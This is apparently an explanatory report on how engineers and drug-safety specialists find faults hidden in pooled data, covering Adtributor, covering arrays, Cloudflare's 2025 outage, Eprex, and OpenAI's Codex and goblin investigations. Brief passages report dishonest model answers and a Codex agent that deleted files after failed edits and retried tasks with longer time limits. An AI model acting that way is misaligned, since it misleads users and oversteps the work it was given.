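For data centre X, p and q are both 0.94, so the surprise is zero. For tablets, p is 0.25 and q is zero, so the surprise is 0.125. For mobiles, it is 0.084. For each way of dividing the traffic, the tool adds slices in order of surprise, skipping any that explain less than 10% of the change, until the slices together explain more than 67%. It then ranks the resulting sets by total surprise. Mobiles and tablets score 0.209. A set of three advertisers also explains the loss but scores only 0.040, and data centre X scores zero.

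Bhagwan and colleagues tested the tool on 128 alerts from two weeks of real data. It was right more than 95% of the time and found some causes that human investigators had missed. In one case, an error in a configuration file stopped users of certain browser versions from seeing advertisements. An AI product could have a similar fault in one version of its app.

The tool considers only one kind of difference at a time, such as device or data centre, so it can't single out a combination such as mobile users in data centre X. Bhagwan and colleagues justify this by noting that combined causes were very rare in about a year of alerts. However, those alerts were based on the system's totals, and a fault that needs two conditions is less likely to change the totals noticeably, so combined causes may be more common than the alerts suggest.

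The whole method has the same limit, because the search starts only after a total has moved. Adtributor helps engineers locate a fault they have already noticed, but it can't help with a fault too diluted to visibly move the total.

### How many settings must coincide?

Engineers can also look for combined faults before a release by testing combinations of settings. They can't test every combination, but most of that work would be unnecessary. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) presents data from several kinds of software in which combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures. The US standards agency NIST, where Kuhn has continued this research, has concluded from thousands of failure reports that all or nearly all failures involve at most about six variables.

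If every fault in a program depends on at most two settings, engineers can trigger them all by testing every pair of settings in every on/off combination. Each test covers many pairs at once, so this takes few tests. For three settings, four tests are enough.

| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

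Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of on and off. A table with this property is called a *covering array*. It saves few tests here, because three settings have only eight combinations, but the saving grows quickly as settings are added. With 60 settings, ten tests cover all four combinations for each of the 1,770 pairs.

In the first of the ten tests, every flag is off. In the other nine, each flag is on in exactly five tests, and no two flags are on in the same five. There are 126 ways to choose five tests from nine, which is enough for 60 flags. Any two flags are both off in the first test. Because their sets of five tests differ, each flag is on at least once while the other is off. And because two sets of five cannot fit into nine tests without overlapping, both flags are on together at least once.

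Arrays that cover groups of three or more settings need more tests than those that cover pairs. NIST offers a tool that generates arrays for groups of two to six settings and describes them as practical for most applications.

Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim to settings with few possible values and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning did not meet the second condition, because it appeared only after a session sat idle and then continued. Testing every pair of flags would have missed it if each test had been a fresh session. Prompt text does not meet the first condition, because it can take practically any value.

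### Cloudflare's alternating files

The methods above assume that a change affects the part of the service that received it. The 18 November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, showed what can happen when that assumption fails.

Cloudflare's network uses a machine-learning model to judge whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file that lists its inputs, called features. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers began changing the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, one part of the database at a time. On the parts with the new permissions, the query returned duplicate entries, and the file grew to more than twice its normal size. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that read it crashed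 when the file exceeded the limit of 200.

Each file was good or bad depending on which part of the database answered the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again as files of both kinds went out. Cloudflare's engineers found this very unusual for an internal error and suspected an attack. By coincidence, the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down at the same time, and some engineers thought an attacker was targeting both. The fluctuation stopped only when every part of the database had the new permissions and every file was bad.

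The outage was easy to notice, and an automated test detected it at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers. Engineers were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, about two hours later. They had a good file in place across the network at 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

The gradual change to the database did not act as a canary, because the changed part supplied a file to every machine on the network. Comparing those machines would have revealed nothing, since they all got the same file. Gandalf's location test might even have ruled out the database change, because the machines that failed were not the ones that had changed. If each file had carried a label naming the part of the database that produced it, the failures would have matched the parts with the new permissions exactly. Engineers could probably have seen this after a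 few alternations between working and failing.

A second, unrelated difference changed the symptoms. Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles their traffic. A single bad file caused error pages for customers on the new version. On the old version it caused no errors, but every request got a bot score of zero, so websites that used the scores to block bots also blocked real people. Websites on the old version that did not use the scores were unaffected.

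### What carries over to AI

Many of these practices apply directly to AI because they only involve counting. An AI company can check the sizes of its experiment groups, assign users to layers independently, label each response with the versions that produced it, and match crashes to rollouts without judging any answers.

Canary analysis is harder to transfer to AI services. A web server produces an error code and a response time for every request with almost no extra work. If an AI service gets 100 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a canary, the canary needs less than two minutes to collect the 1,140 requests required to detect a rise in its error rate from 2% to 4%. But somebody has to grade a fluent answer to find out whether it is wrong, careless or dishonest.

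Suppose the company can grade 10,000 responses a day. If it picks them at random from all traffic, only 100 come from the canary, and detecting the same doubling in bad answers takes nearly eight days. If it picks half from the canary and half from the control, detection takes five and a half hours. With the automated grader described earlier, which catches 70% of bad responses and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the same split takes 29 hours.

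Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. If a release doubles the rate of dishonest answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, perfect grading needs about 23,500 responses per group to detect the change. The imperfect grader needs about 1.8 million, or almost a year at this pace, because its false alarms far outnumber the real cases. If people read everything it flags and discarded the false alarms without making errors, about 34,000 responses per group would be enough, and they would read about 3,400 in all. The comparison would take a week, which is slow for a company that releases every day but feasible for a major new model.

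Covering arrays also take more work when answers have to be graded. In ordinary software, one test run often shows whether a combination works, but an AI product needs a sample of answers for each of the ten combinations. To detect a doubling from 2% to 4% in any of them, with a correction for ten comparisons, the company would need about 21,000 perfectly graded responses, including a baseline.

Bad answers also mostly lack the fault types that Gandalf relies on, because they leave only text rather than an error message that software can group with others like it. Complaints that "Claude got worse" resemble the generic timeouts that led Gandalf to miss a real fault. A model could sort bad answers into more specific types, such as forgotten instructions or stray characters, but its sorting errors would add noise.

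Conversations can also carry errors from the canary to the control. Google warns that a canary's response can change a client's next request, which may then go to the control. In a chatbot, this happens whenever a conversation moves between versions, because each new request includes the earlier answers. If the canary makes a mistake in the third answer, the control may repeat it in the fourth, making the two groups look more alike than they are. The company can prevent this by keeping each conversation on one version, but if the product has a memory that lasts between conversations, the company has to keep each user on one version.

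Engineers can also copy real requests to the new version without showing users its answers, a technique called *traffic teeing*. Graders can then compare the two versions' answers to the same request, which removes the differences between users and reduces the number of grades needed. Traffic teeing requires extra computing, and it works poorly for agents because users can't reply to answers they never see, and a copied command to send an email might send it twice.

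## How does drug safety find a signal when one name covers many products?

Drug safety specialists often don't know how many people took a drug, whereas reliability engineers can usually count the requests that each version served. Clinical trials are too small to reveal every rare harm, so once a drug is on sale, regulators collect *spontaneous reports*, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients describe harms they suspect it caused. These reports don't count the people who took the drug without trouble. Most harms don't reach the regulators either. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* gives an estimate that people report only about 6% of adverse events, though this varies by type of event.

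An AI company that reads complaints on social media is in much the same position. In both fields, one name can also cover several products. A drug may come in different formulations, packages and batches, and a report that gives only the drug's name doesn't distinguish between them.

### Shares of reports instead of rates

Drug safety specialists can't calculate how often a drug causes harm without knowing how many people took it. They can still check for *disproportionality*, which means that an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard measures, which use four counts.

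| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the event's share of reports about the drug, divided by its share of reports about all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, which makes little difference when the event is rare:

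ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

The *information component* (IC) compares the number of reports of the event with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated:

IC = log₂ [a × (a + b + c + d) / ((a + b) × (a + c))]

An IC of zero means that the event appears as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling.

Suppose that an event accounts for 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. One drug's old formulation has 9,000 reports, of which 45 describe the event, and its new formulation has 1,000, of which 30 do. The event's share is 0.5% for the old formulation and 3% for the new one, but 0.75% across all 10,000 of the drug's reports.

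| Measure | Whole drug | New formulation alone | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 1.5 | 6 | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-square of at least 4 |
| ROR | 1.5 | 6.2 | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| IC | 0.58 | 2.58 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |

Pooling reports from different formulations dilutes a signal just as pooling requests does. Suppose the new formulation supplies a tenth of the drug's reports and has a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 6, while the old formulation is no worse than other drugs and has a PRR of 1. The PRR for the whole drug is then 1 + 0.1 × (6 − 1) = 1.5. It would reach 2 only if the new formulation supplied a fifth of the drug's reports.

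The other two rules would still detect this problem in the pooled reports. With 75 events, the lower end of the confidence interval for the ROR is about 1.2, which is above 1. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that a threshold on the lower end of the interval works better alone than with a threshold on the ratio itself. But a threshold on the lower end also fails if the affected group is small enough. If the new formulation had only 200 of the 10,000 reports, six of them describing the event, the pooled PRR would be 1.1 and its interval would start at 0.84. For the new formulation alone, the PRR would still be 6, with an interval starting at 2.7.

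These measures also miss a fault that increases every kind of complaint equally. If a bad formulation made all side effects twice as common, each would keep its usual share of the reports and every PRR would stay at 1. The European Medicines Agency also suggests watching the total number of reports for each product, because a sudden change may indicate a problem with its quality.

### What a signal proves

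A result above the threshold shows that people report an event unusually often with a drug. It doesn't show that the drug causes the event, or how many patients are at risk. In the example, if 400 of the new formulation's 970 other reports had never arrived, the event's share would be 30 in 600 and the PRR would rise to 10, even though the drug had harmed the same number of people.

Specialists therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. They check whether doctors already know about the reaction, then read the individual reports for other explanations, such as the patient's illness or another drug. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) applied the PRR to 15 new drugs with many reports in the UK and found 481 signals. About 70% were known reactions, which is good evidence that the method finds real reactions. Another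 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further work.

Some signals turn out to be false. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. Reports of the nerve disease ALS were disproportionately common among people taking statins, but later studies of patients found no increased risk. Cutroneo and colleagues also warn against using the ratios to rank drugs by safety, because doctors and patients may report problems with one drug more readily than with another.

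### One adjusted figure or several separate ones

Specialists can divide reports by age, sex or country as well as by formulation, and use the groups in two ways. *Stratified analysis* calculates what to expect in each group and then combines the results into one adjusted figure. *Subgroup analysis* keeps a separate figure for each group.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, the 1,000 reports with 30 events came from children and the other 9,000 from adults, all taking the same formulation. If the event's background share is 0.5% at every age, the expected counts are five events in children and 45 in adults. A stratified analysis divides the 75 observed events by the expected total of 50, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A subgroup analysis calculates a separate ratio for each group, 6 for children and 1 for adults, which shows that the problem is in children.

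Stratification corrects a different error, such as an apparent signal that comes only from the number of children among a drug's users. If 3% of children's reports described the event no matter which drug they took, the expected total would be 30 + 45 = 75, and the adjusted ratio would be 1.

For a first search, subgroup analysis seems to be better. In a comparison cited by the European Medicines Agency, it consistently outperformed stratified analysis. In large international databases, it also found more real reactions than pooled analysis, and a smaller proportion of its signals were false. The benefits were less certain in small databases, where some groups have very few reports. Dividing the reports by age or country was most promising, though the best choice depended on the database.

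*Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023) found a similar advantage in US data. Dividing the reports by age produced 78 signals and dividing them by sex produced 67, compared with 58 without any division. Both divisions detected a larger share of the real reactions, and a larger share of their signals were real. But even the analysis by age scored only 0.468 on the c-statistic, which measures how well a method separates real reactions from false ones. Guessing would score about 0.5.

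### Eprex and the rubber stoppers

Epoetin alfa is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States as Eprex, mainly for anaemia in kidney patients. In 1998 the company changed the formulation in most of those countries but kept the name Eprex. It replaced human serum albumin, a blood protein that stabilised the drug, with a detergent called polysorbate 80, because a product from human blood might in theory carry infections.

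Some patients then developed *pure red cell aplasia*, in which the bone marrow almost completely stops producing red blood cells. Their immune systems had made antibodies against the drug, and these also neutralised the patients' own hormone. Doctors had reported three such cases in the decade before the change. *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* (Bennett, Luminari and colleagues, 2004) reports 13 cases from France alone between 1998 and 2000, 12 of them in patients who had received Eprex.

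In December 2001, the UK regulator issued a safety message covering 40 cases, as BioCentury's *Eprex erythropoeitin alfa regulatory update* (2001) reported. The rise in cases had begun at least three years earlier. Two months after the message, *Pure red-cell aplasia and antierythropoietin antibodies in patients treated with recombinant erythropoietin* (2002) described 13 patients to the wider medical profession. In December 2002, European authorities told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients.

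A single clinic's experience helps explain the delay. Boven, Stryker and colleagues (2005), in *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation*, estimate that the worst form of the product caused 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years at the peak. At that rate, a clinic with 100 patients would expect about one case every 22 years. Diagnosis also came an average of nine months after the first dose, so even a doctor who knew the drug had recently changed had little reason to connect the disease with the change.

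Bennett and colleagues counted cases from January 1998 to April 2004 and found 175 with Eprex, 11 with Neorecormon (a rival product) and five with Epogen, the American brand of epoetin alfa. The active ingredient alone therefore couldn't explain the problem. According to *Biosimilars 101*, identifying the responsible product was still slow and difficult, although only three drugs of this type were on the market.

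Comparing groups of patients narrowed down the cause. Boven and colleagues attributed 206 cases to Eprex and estimated how many patients had received each form of it. They found no cases in 871,098 patient-years of injections into a vein and 201 in 1,244,970 patient-years under the skin. No cases occurred in cancer patients, perhaps because they took the drug for less time and had weaker immune systems.

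Chemists at Johnson & Johnson then found that polysorbate had drawn unexpected substances out of the rubber stoppers in some syringes. The substances were absent from syringes with polysorbate and coated stoppers, and from syringes with albumin and uncoated stoppers. In mice, they strengthened the immune reaction to a test protein. The company had used rubber stoppers since 1994, apparently without trouble, so the fault occurred only when polysorbate was combined with uncoated stoppers.

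For 2001 to 2003, when both types of stopper were on sale, Boven and colleagues compared patients who had injected Eprex under the skin.

| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate syringe, uncoated stopper | 142 | 308,232 | 4.61 |
| Polysorbate syringe, coated stopper | 1 | 38,608 | 0.26 |
| Polysorbate vial | 1 | 27,794 | 0.36 |
| Albumin formulation | 2 | 42,305 | 0.47 |
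| All forms | 146 | 416,939 | 3.50 |

By then the faulty form made up about three quarters of this exposure, so the pooled rate was still 3.50, compared with 4.61 for the faulty form alone. Pooling lowered the rate more over longer periods and in wider groups. From 1989 to April 2004, the rate was 3.43 for the faulty form, 1.61 for all Eprex injected under the skin, and 0.95 when patients who received it into a vein are also included.

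The comparison strongly implicates the uncoated syringes, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Boven and colleagues report a 17-fold difference, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 707. The rate for coated stoppers rests on one case, and a second would have halved the difference. For 46 of the 182 cases that they attributed to uncoated syringes over the whole period, they assumed from what was on sale in the country that the patient had used a syringe. Coated syringes had also been in use for less time, and the disease takes months to appear, so some cases may not yet have appeared. Johnson & Johnson paid for the study and stood to benefit if the cause was one it had already removed.

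Other scientists disputed the explanation. Hermeling, Jiskoot and Crommelin (2006), in *Reaction to the paper*, argued that micelles, tiny clusters of polysorbate molecules that could carry the drug, were still a possible cause. Schellekens and Jiskoot (2006) called the cause an "unresolved mystery" in the subtitle of *Erhythropoetin-associated PRCA*. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* mentions another proposal, that the drug was less stable in heat without albumin.

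Several repairs took place at about the same time, so the results can't show which one lowered the rate. The company improved refrigeration, doctors switched patients to injections into a vein, and coated stoppers replaced uncoated ones in all syringes in April 2003. According to Bennett and colleagues, the rate fell by 83% after changes to storage, handling and administration. An operator that undoes three changes on one day has the same difficulty learning which one mattered.

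### Reports without a batch number

An analyst can calculate a ratio for one formulation or batch only if the reports identify it, a property called *traceability*. According to *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product*, EU rules require reports on biological medicines, such as epoetin, to give the brand name and batch number.

In practice, reports often omit the batch number. *Biosimilars in Oncology* cites 2020 figures from Klein and colleagues showing that 76% of reports on biological medicines had a traceable brand name but only 5% had a batch number. The number is on the packaging, but some products' barcodes don't include it, so someone has to copy it out.

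Suppose one batch is faulty and an analyst needs three reports that include its batch number. If 5% of reports include the batch number, the analyst will need 60 reports of the harm on average. If people report only 6% of harms, about 1,000 patients will be harmed before the analyst gets those three reports. The 6% is an average over many kinds of harm, and doctors probably report rare and serious diseases more often.

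If batch numbers were missing at random, the gaps would not bias comparisons between batches. In the earlier example, if a random 76% of reports named the formulation, the new formulation would have about 760 identifiable reports with 23 events, and its PRR would still be about 6. But if doctors look up the batch only when they already suspect it, the suspected batch will seem worse than it is.

A product with many names causes the opposite problem. The company Welding sells a synthetic version of the bone drug teriparatide under 11 brand names in different European countries. If each brand had one report of the same reaction, an analyst who looked at each brand separately would never reach three reports. Because the product is synthetic, it also falls outside the EU rule on brand and batch. Participants at a 2021 World Health Organization consultation agreed that reports should include the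 common name, brand, manufacturer, batch number and country of origin, according to *WHO informal consultation on revision of guidelines*.

The number of products sharing one common name has grown since Eprex. Many copies of epoetin went on sale in Thailand, which later had a high rate of pure red cell aplasia. Halim, Brinks and colleagues (2014) bought 12 of these copies from pharmacies to test their quality, in *How Bio-questionable are the Different Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Copy Products in Thailand?*

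### How one drug can hide another's signal

Every ratio compares a drug with all the others, so one drug that is notorious for an event can make the rest look safe. Suppose a new drug has 2,000 reports, of which six, or 0.3%, describe a certain event. All other drugs together have a million reports, of which 2,000, or 0.2%, describe it. The new drug's PRR is therefore 1.5, which, with so few events, is not a signal under any of the usual rules. But suppose one notorious drug accounts for 20,000 of the million reports and 1,500 of the 2,000 events. Without that drug, the background share is 500 in 980,000, or 0.05%, and the new drug's PRR is 5.9.

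*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* measured this kind of masking in US reports of bone death. Its 34 control drugs had no expected connection to the disease, so their RORs should have been about 1. All were below 1, with a median of 0.16, so another drug would have needed about six times the controls' reporting odds to reach an ROR of 1. The median rose to 0.38 when the researchers removed reports on certain bone drugs and on HIV drugs that were the subject of lawsuits, and to 0.44 when they also removed reports on glucocorticoids, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs.

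Masking this severe seems to be unusual, since *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* notes that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. Analysts can still check for it easily by removing the dominant drug and recalculating the ratios. An AI company could do the same with complaints. If an old app version with a known bug generates most complaints about lost messages, a milder fault of the same kind in a new version may stand out only after the company removes the old version's complaints from the analysis.

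### When publicity produces reports

News of a possible harm can prompt reports of it, which specialists call *stimulated reporting*. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* examined New Zealand patients' switch to a generic brand of the antidepressant venlafaxine. The national centre received an average of six reports a month before any media coverage, 25.5 after press articles and 79 during four months of television coverage.

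The thirteenfold rise in reports could have several causes. Viewers may have reported symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, or blamed the drug for an unrelated illness. They may also have developed real symptoms because they expected them, which is the *nocebo* effect in the title. A real difference between the brands could have produced some of the reports too. The count alone isn't enough to separate these causes, so it doesn't establish that the new brand was thirteen times as harmful.

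Disproportionality measures such as the PRR stay the same if media coverage makes people report every problem with a drug more often, but they can rise if the coverage names a particular harm. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, five of which mention hair loss, and the background share is 0.5%. A news story then prompts 20 more people to report hair loss they already had. The PRR rises from 1 to 4.9, even though hair loss has not become more common. *Alopecia Risk With GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists* could not rule out such an effect for the weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide, because reports of hair loss jumped around the time the US regulator drew attention to it in 2023. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend tracking the ratio over time and comparing it before and after the publicity.

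Publicity biases a comparison between versions of a drug less when the people reporting cases don't know which version the patient took. Doctors who had read about Eprex were presumably more likely to report a case in a patient who took it, which could exaggerate the difference between Eprex and its rivals. But few of them would have known which type of stopper was in the syringe. Boven and colleagues therefore considered their comparison between forms of Eprex valid, although they warned against comparing rates between manufacturers.

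### What an AI operator can do that a regulator can't

An AI company can use the same four-cell table to compare complaints about different app versions or models of a product such as ChatGPT. For anything its servers record, it can also log every request with the configuration that served it, then divide complaints by requests. The resulting rate would reveal a version that doubled complaints of every kind, while the PRR would not.

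The case of rofecoxib, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks, suggests how much exposure records can help. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that insurance and medical records could have revealed the danger in 2000 or 2001, about four years before it appeared in spontaneous reports. Heart attacks are common, and many of the patients were already at risk, so doctors had little reason to blame the drug. Ordinary chatbot mistakes are probably similar, since a user who gets a wrong answer may assume the question was hard and report nothing.

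The company can also replay a case by sending the same conversation to the old and new versions as often as necessary, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again with a different stopper. If a fault appears in 5% of attempts, 60 replays give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The company needs a copy of the old configuration and permission to use the conversation. Replaying may still not reproduce a fault that depended on temporary server conditions, as Anthropic's compiler fault of 2025 did.

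AI companies have less time to find a signal. Uncoated Eprex syringes with polysorbate were on sale for about five years, long enough for 182 cases to accumulate. The instruction that made Claude Code worse at programming in April 2026 lasted four days. The European Medicines Agency's guideline mentions that researchers have tested signal detection with monthly summaries, but a four-day fault could begin and end between two summaries. If a faulty version reaches 500 users before the next update, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of getting at least three reports is about 1.4%.

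Diagnosis is also less certain for AI incidents than for drug reactions. Boven and colleagues counted a case only if the patient had a positive antibody test as well as the expected blood results. There is no comparable test for a complaint that a model has become "forgetful", so two reviewers may disagree about whether to include it in the table.

Users usually know less about their configuration than patients who still have the box know about their drug. A company can attach the configuration automatically to a complaint sent through its own app, but not to an anonymous post on social media. When the configuration is attached, it helps that users don't know it, for the same reason as with the Eprex stoppers. Users who have read that Claude is getting worse may complain more, but if they don't know which experiment group they are in, the publicity should affect all the groups about equally.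 The company can then compare complaints between groups in the same week, even during a scandal.

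## When do differences between users reveal the cause?

Boven and colleagues could implicate one kind of Eprex syringe because some patients had received other forms of the drug and, for most cases, the researchers could work out which form the patient had received. An AI company can make the same kind of comparison when it knows which configuration served each request. OpenAI has published accounts of three investigations that relied on such records, beginning with one into its coding agent Codex.

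### The Codex investigation of October 2025

Complaints about Codex had grown since OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, but the product's main metrics showed nothing wrong. In late October OpenAI had a group of engineers spend a week solely on thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

The company first made users' complaints more informative. The day after announcing the investigation, it released a version of the command-line client with an improved feedback command. Users marked a conversation as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and could add a description. Engineers could then trace that conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

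The "good result" option gives engineers a baseline for comparison. Suppose that 30% of the bad results come from older machines. If 30% of the good results do too, the older machines are probably not the cause, but if only 10% do, engineers should look at those machines closely. People who report good results are not typical users, but they have no obvious reason to end up on one kind of chip more than another.

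The engineers also trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention (how many people keep using the product) to the AI model, client version, operating system, time of day, cluster of machines, hardware and subscription plan. Nobody has to grade an answer to measure retention, so it can cover all the traffic. But if old machines do more of their work at busy times, when more people give up, retention will be lower on those machines even if nothing is wrong with them. Including the time of day in the statistical model can correct this, but engineers can correct only for differences they thought to include.

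Evaluations largely avoid the problem because engineers can run the same tasks on every type of machine. OpenAI did this and found slight performance problems on some of its older hardware. The retention models gave this result some support, and the company took the hardware out of service. OpenAI did not publish the size of either effect, but agreement between two methods with different weaknesses is better evidence than either result alone.

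| What the engineers examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Hardware types | Slightly worse performance on some older machines |
| Long conversations | Worse results each time Codex replaced the conversation with a summary |
| File edits | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again |
| Slow tasks | The model sometimes retried a task with a longer time limit |
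| Selection of the next token | A bug that made some answers change language in mid-sentence |
| Client versions from 0.40 onward | No loss of quality |
| Two months of prompt changes | No loss of quality |
| Web search on or off | No loss of quality |
| The API that passes requests to the model | Two extra line breaks in the input, with no effect on performance |

Version 0.45 of the client improved file editing, and the evaluations comparing client versions showed the expected benefit, with equal performance and about 10% fewer tokens. The evaluations could therefore detect at least one real change between versions, which makes their failure to find a loss of quality more convincing.

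When a conversation nearly fills the amount of text the model can process at once, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. After several rounds, the model may be working from a summary of a summary. A growing share of sessions used these summaries, so average results could get worse even if no new version of Codex was worse than the last.

The language bug, which was in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose, affected less than 0.25% of sessions. In one session, the model's answer about a piece of code changed from English to Korean. If the bug affected the full 0.25% and every affected session counted as bad, an overall bad rate of 2% would rise to about 2.25%. To detect that rise, OpenAI would have to grade about 54,000 sessions from before the bug appeared and as many from after. A program that looked for unexpected changes of language would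 need only about 1,200 sessions for a 95% chance of encountering one. As with the Thai characters in Claude's answers that summer, the symptom was so distinctive that a few good reports were more useful than an average over a very large number of sessions.

OpenAI also removed more than 60 feature flags and was removing 80 more, to reduce the number of possible causes. If those 140 were the only flags, there were 9,730 pairs that might interact badly, and removing the first 60 left 3,160. However, as with the simultaneous repairs to Eprex, removing many flags at once makes it hard to tell which one mattered. OpenAI did not report that any of the flags had caused a problem.

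OpenAI concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints, and it blamed a combination of small faults and changes in how people used Codex. This is plausible but hard to confirm. A dedicated team that spent a week searching any large product would probably find several small faults, even when nobody was complaining. To show that these faults caused the complaints, OpenAI would have to show that they had worsened since September. It reported such a trend for the summaries but not for the hardware or the language bug.

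### Slow programs on some users' computers

The findings do not include one fault that was present during that week. Codex's command-line client does much of its work by starting other programs, such as Python, on the user's computer. A program normally passes its *environment variables*, or named settings, to the programs it starts. The variables LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux and DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on Macs list folders where a program should look for shared libraries, the ready-made code that many programs use.

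From early October 2025, release builds of the Codex client deleted, at startup, every environment variable whose name began with LD_ or DYLD_. This was a security measure, because attackers can use these variables to make a program load malicious code. Codex kept working, but the programs it started could no longer find some of their libraries. Those programs often ran anyway, using a slower library or doing calculations on the ordinary processor that they should have done on a graphics chip.

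In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch lists the people affected, including users of Nvidia's CUDA software for graphics chips, some users of the Conda package system, and people with custom libraries or accounts on scientific computing clusters. Users whose programs found their libraries another way would not have noticed anything.

The history of the code mostly confirms Fitch's dates. That history, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a separate project built on a copy of Codex, shows that the measure was added on 25 September 2025 as an optional setting. OpenAI made it standard in release builds five days later. Fitch names version 0.43.0, released on 1 October, as the first affected version. OpenAI lists the change in its notes for version 0.44.0, which followed within days, but those notes also cover changes from late September, so the change could already have been in 0.43.0. Fitch reported the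 cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a repair within about a day. By then, affected users had had the fault for a little over three months.

The size of the slowdown is less certain. In Fitch's own test, a calculation took about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11.3 times as long. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should have run on a graphics chip, but he gives no individual timings. In the notes for version 0.80.0, which fixed the fault, OpenAI reported "10x+ performance regressions" and thanked Fitch for his investigation. This confirms that OpenAI considered the problem real and serious, but the company may have taken the figure from him. Neither Fitch nor OpenAI estimated how many people were affected.

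OpenAI had little chance of finding this fault with the methods it described. The evaluations covered client versions from 0.40 to the latest, so they must have included affected ones. But deleting the variables doesn't hurt performance on a test machine that doesn't need them. The retention models included the operating system and the client version but not the user's local settings. OpenAI also monitored response times closely and found that they had improved, but this monitoring would not detect a slow Python program on a user's computer if it measured only OpenAI's servers.

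Even a measure of total task time would have changed very little. If 0.2% of tasks took eleven times as long and the rest stayed the same, the average would rise by 2% and the median would hardly change.

The fault may have produced one of the symptoms that OpenAI did report. Users complained that tasks took too long, and engineers saw the model retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. They attributed this to the persistence that OpenAI had designed into the model. But a program that runs eleven times slower is also much more likely to exceed its time limit, so some of those sessions could have come from users whose variables had disappeared. OpenAI has not published anything that would show whether they did.

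The faulty code can't have been the root cause of the early complaints, which began to grow around 15 September, about two weeks before the code existed. It could still have added to the complaints in October. Fitch overstates the case in writing that OpenAI's specialists investigated for weeks and gave up without finding the root cause.

A more obvious fault in the same security code was fixed sooner after it surfaced. Codex crashed on starting if any variable on the user's computer had a name the code couldn't decode, such as one containing a wrongly encoded "Ö". After a user reported this, an OpenAI engineer found that the crash happened in the release build but not in the development build. That difference led him directly to the security code, because development builds skipped it, and he fixed the crash in December 2025. The same lines went on deleting library settings for another month.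 According to a comment beside them, Codex's official Linux releases ignored those settings anyway, so deleting them gave Codex little extra protection there, while the programs it started lost settings they needed.

Fitch used an equally simple comparison. He ran a command in his ordinary terminal and then through Codex, and the variable was present only in the terminal. The computer, the user and the task were all the same, which left very few possible explanations. In its January 2026 *fix*, OpenAI also cites another user's report, which has a lower number and so was filed before his. The company writes there that it had added the security measure as a precaution, not in response to any known attack.

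### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

The second investigation concerned a habit rather than a malfunction. OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, beginning with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that one "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, and that no evaluation or training measure had shown a sudden change.

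OpenAI first counted uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" almost by chance. It was checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to add it to the list. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

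After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, OpenAI examined where the words were appearing. At the time, ChatGPT offered several personalities, and one of them, Nerdy, instructed the model to be playful and to accept that the world is strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

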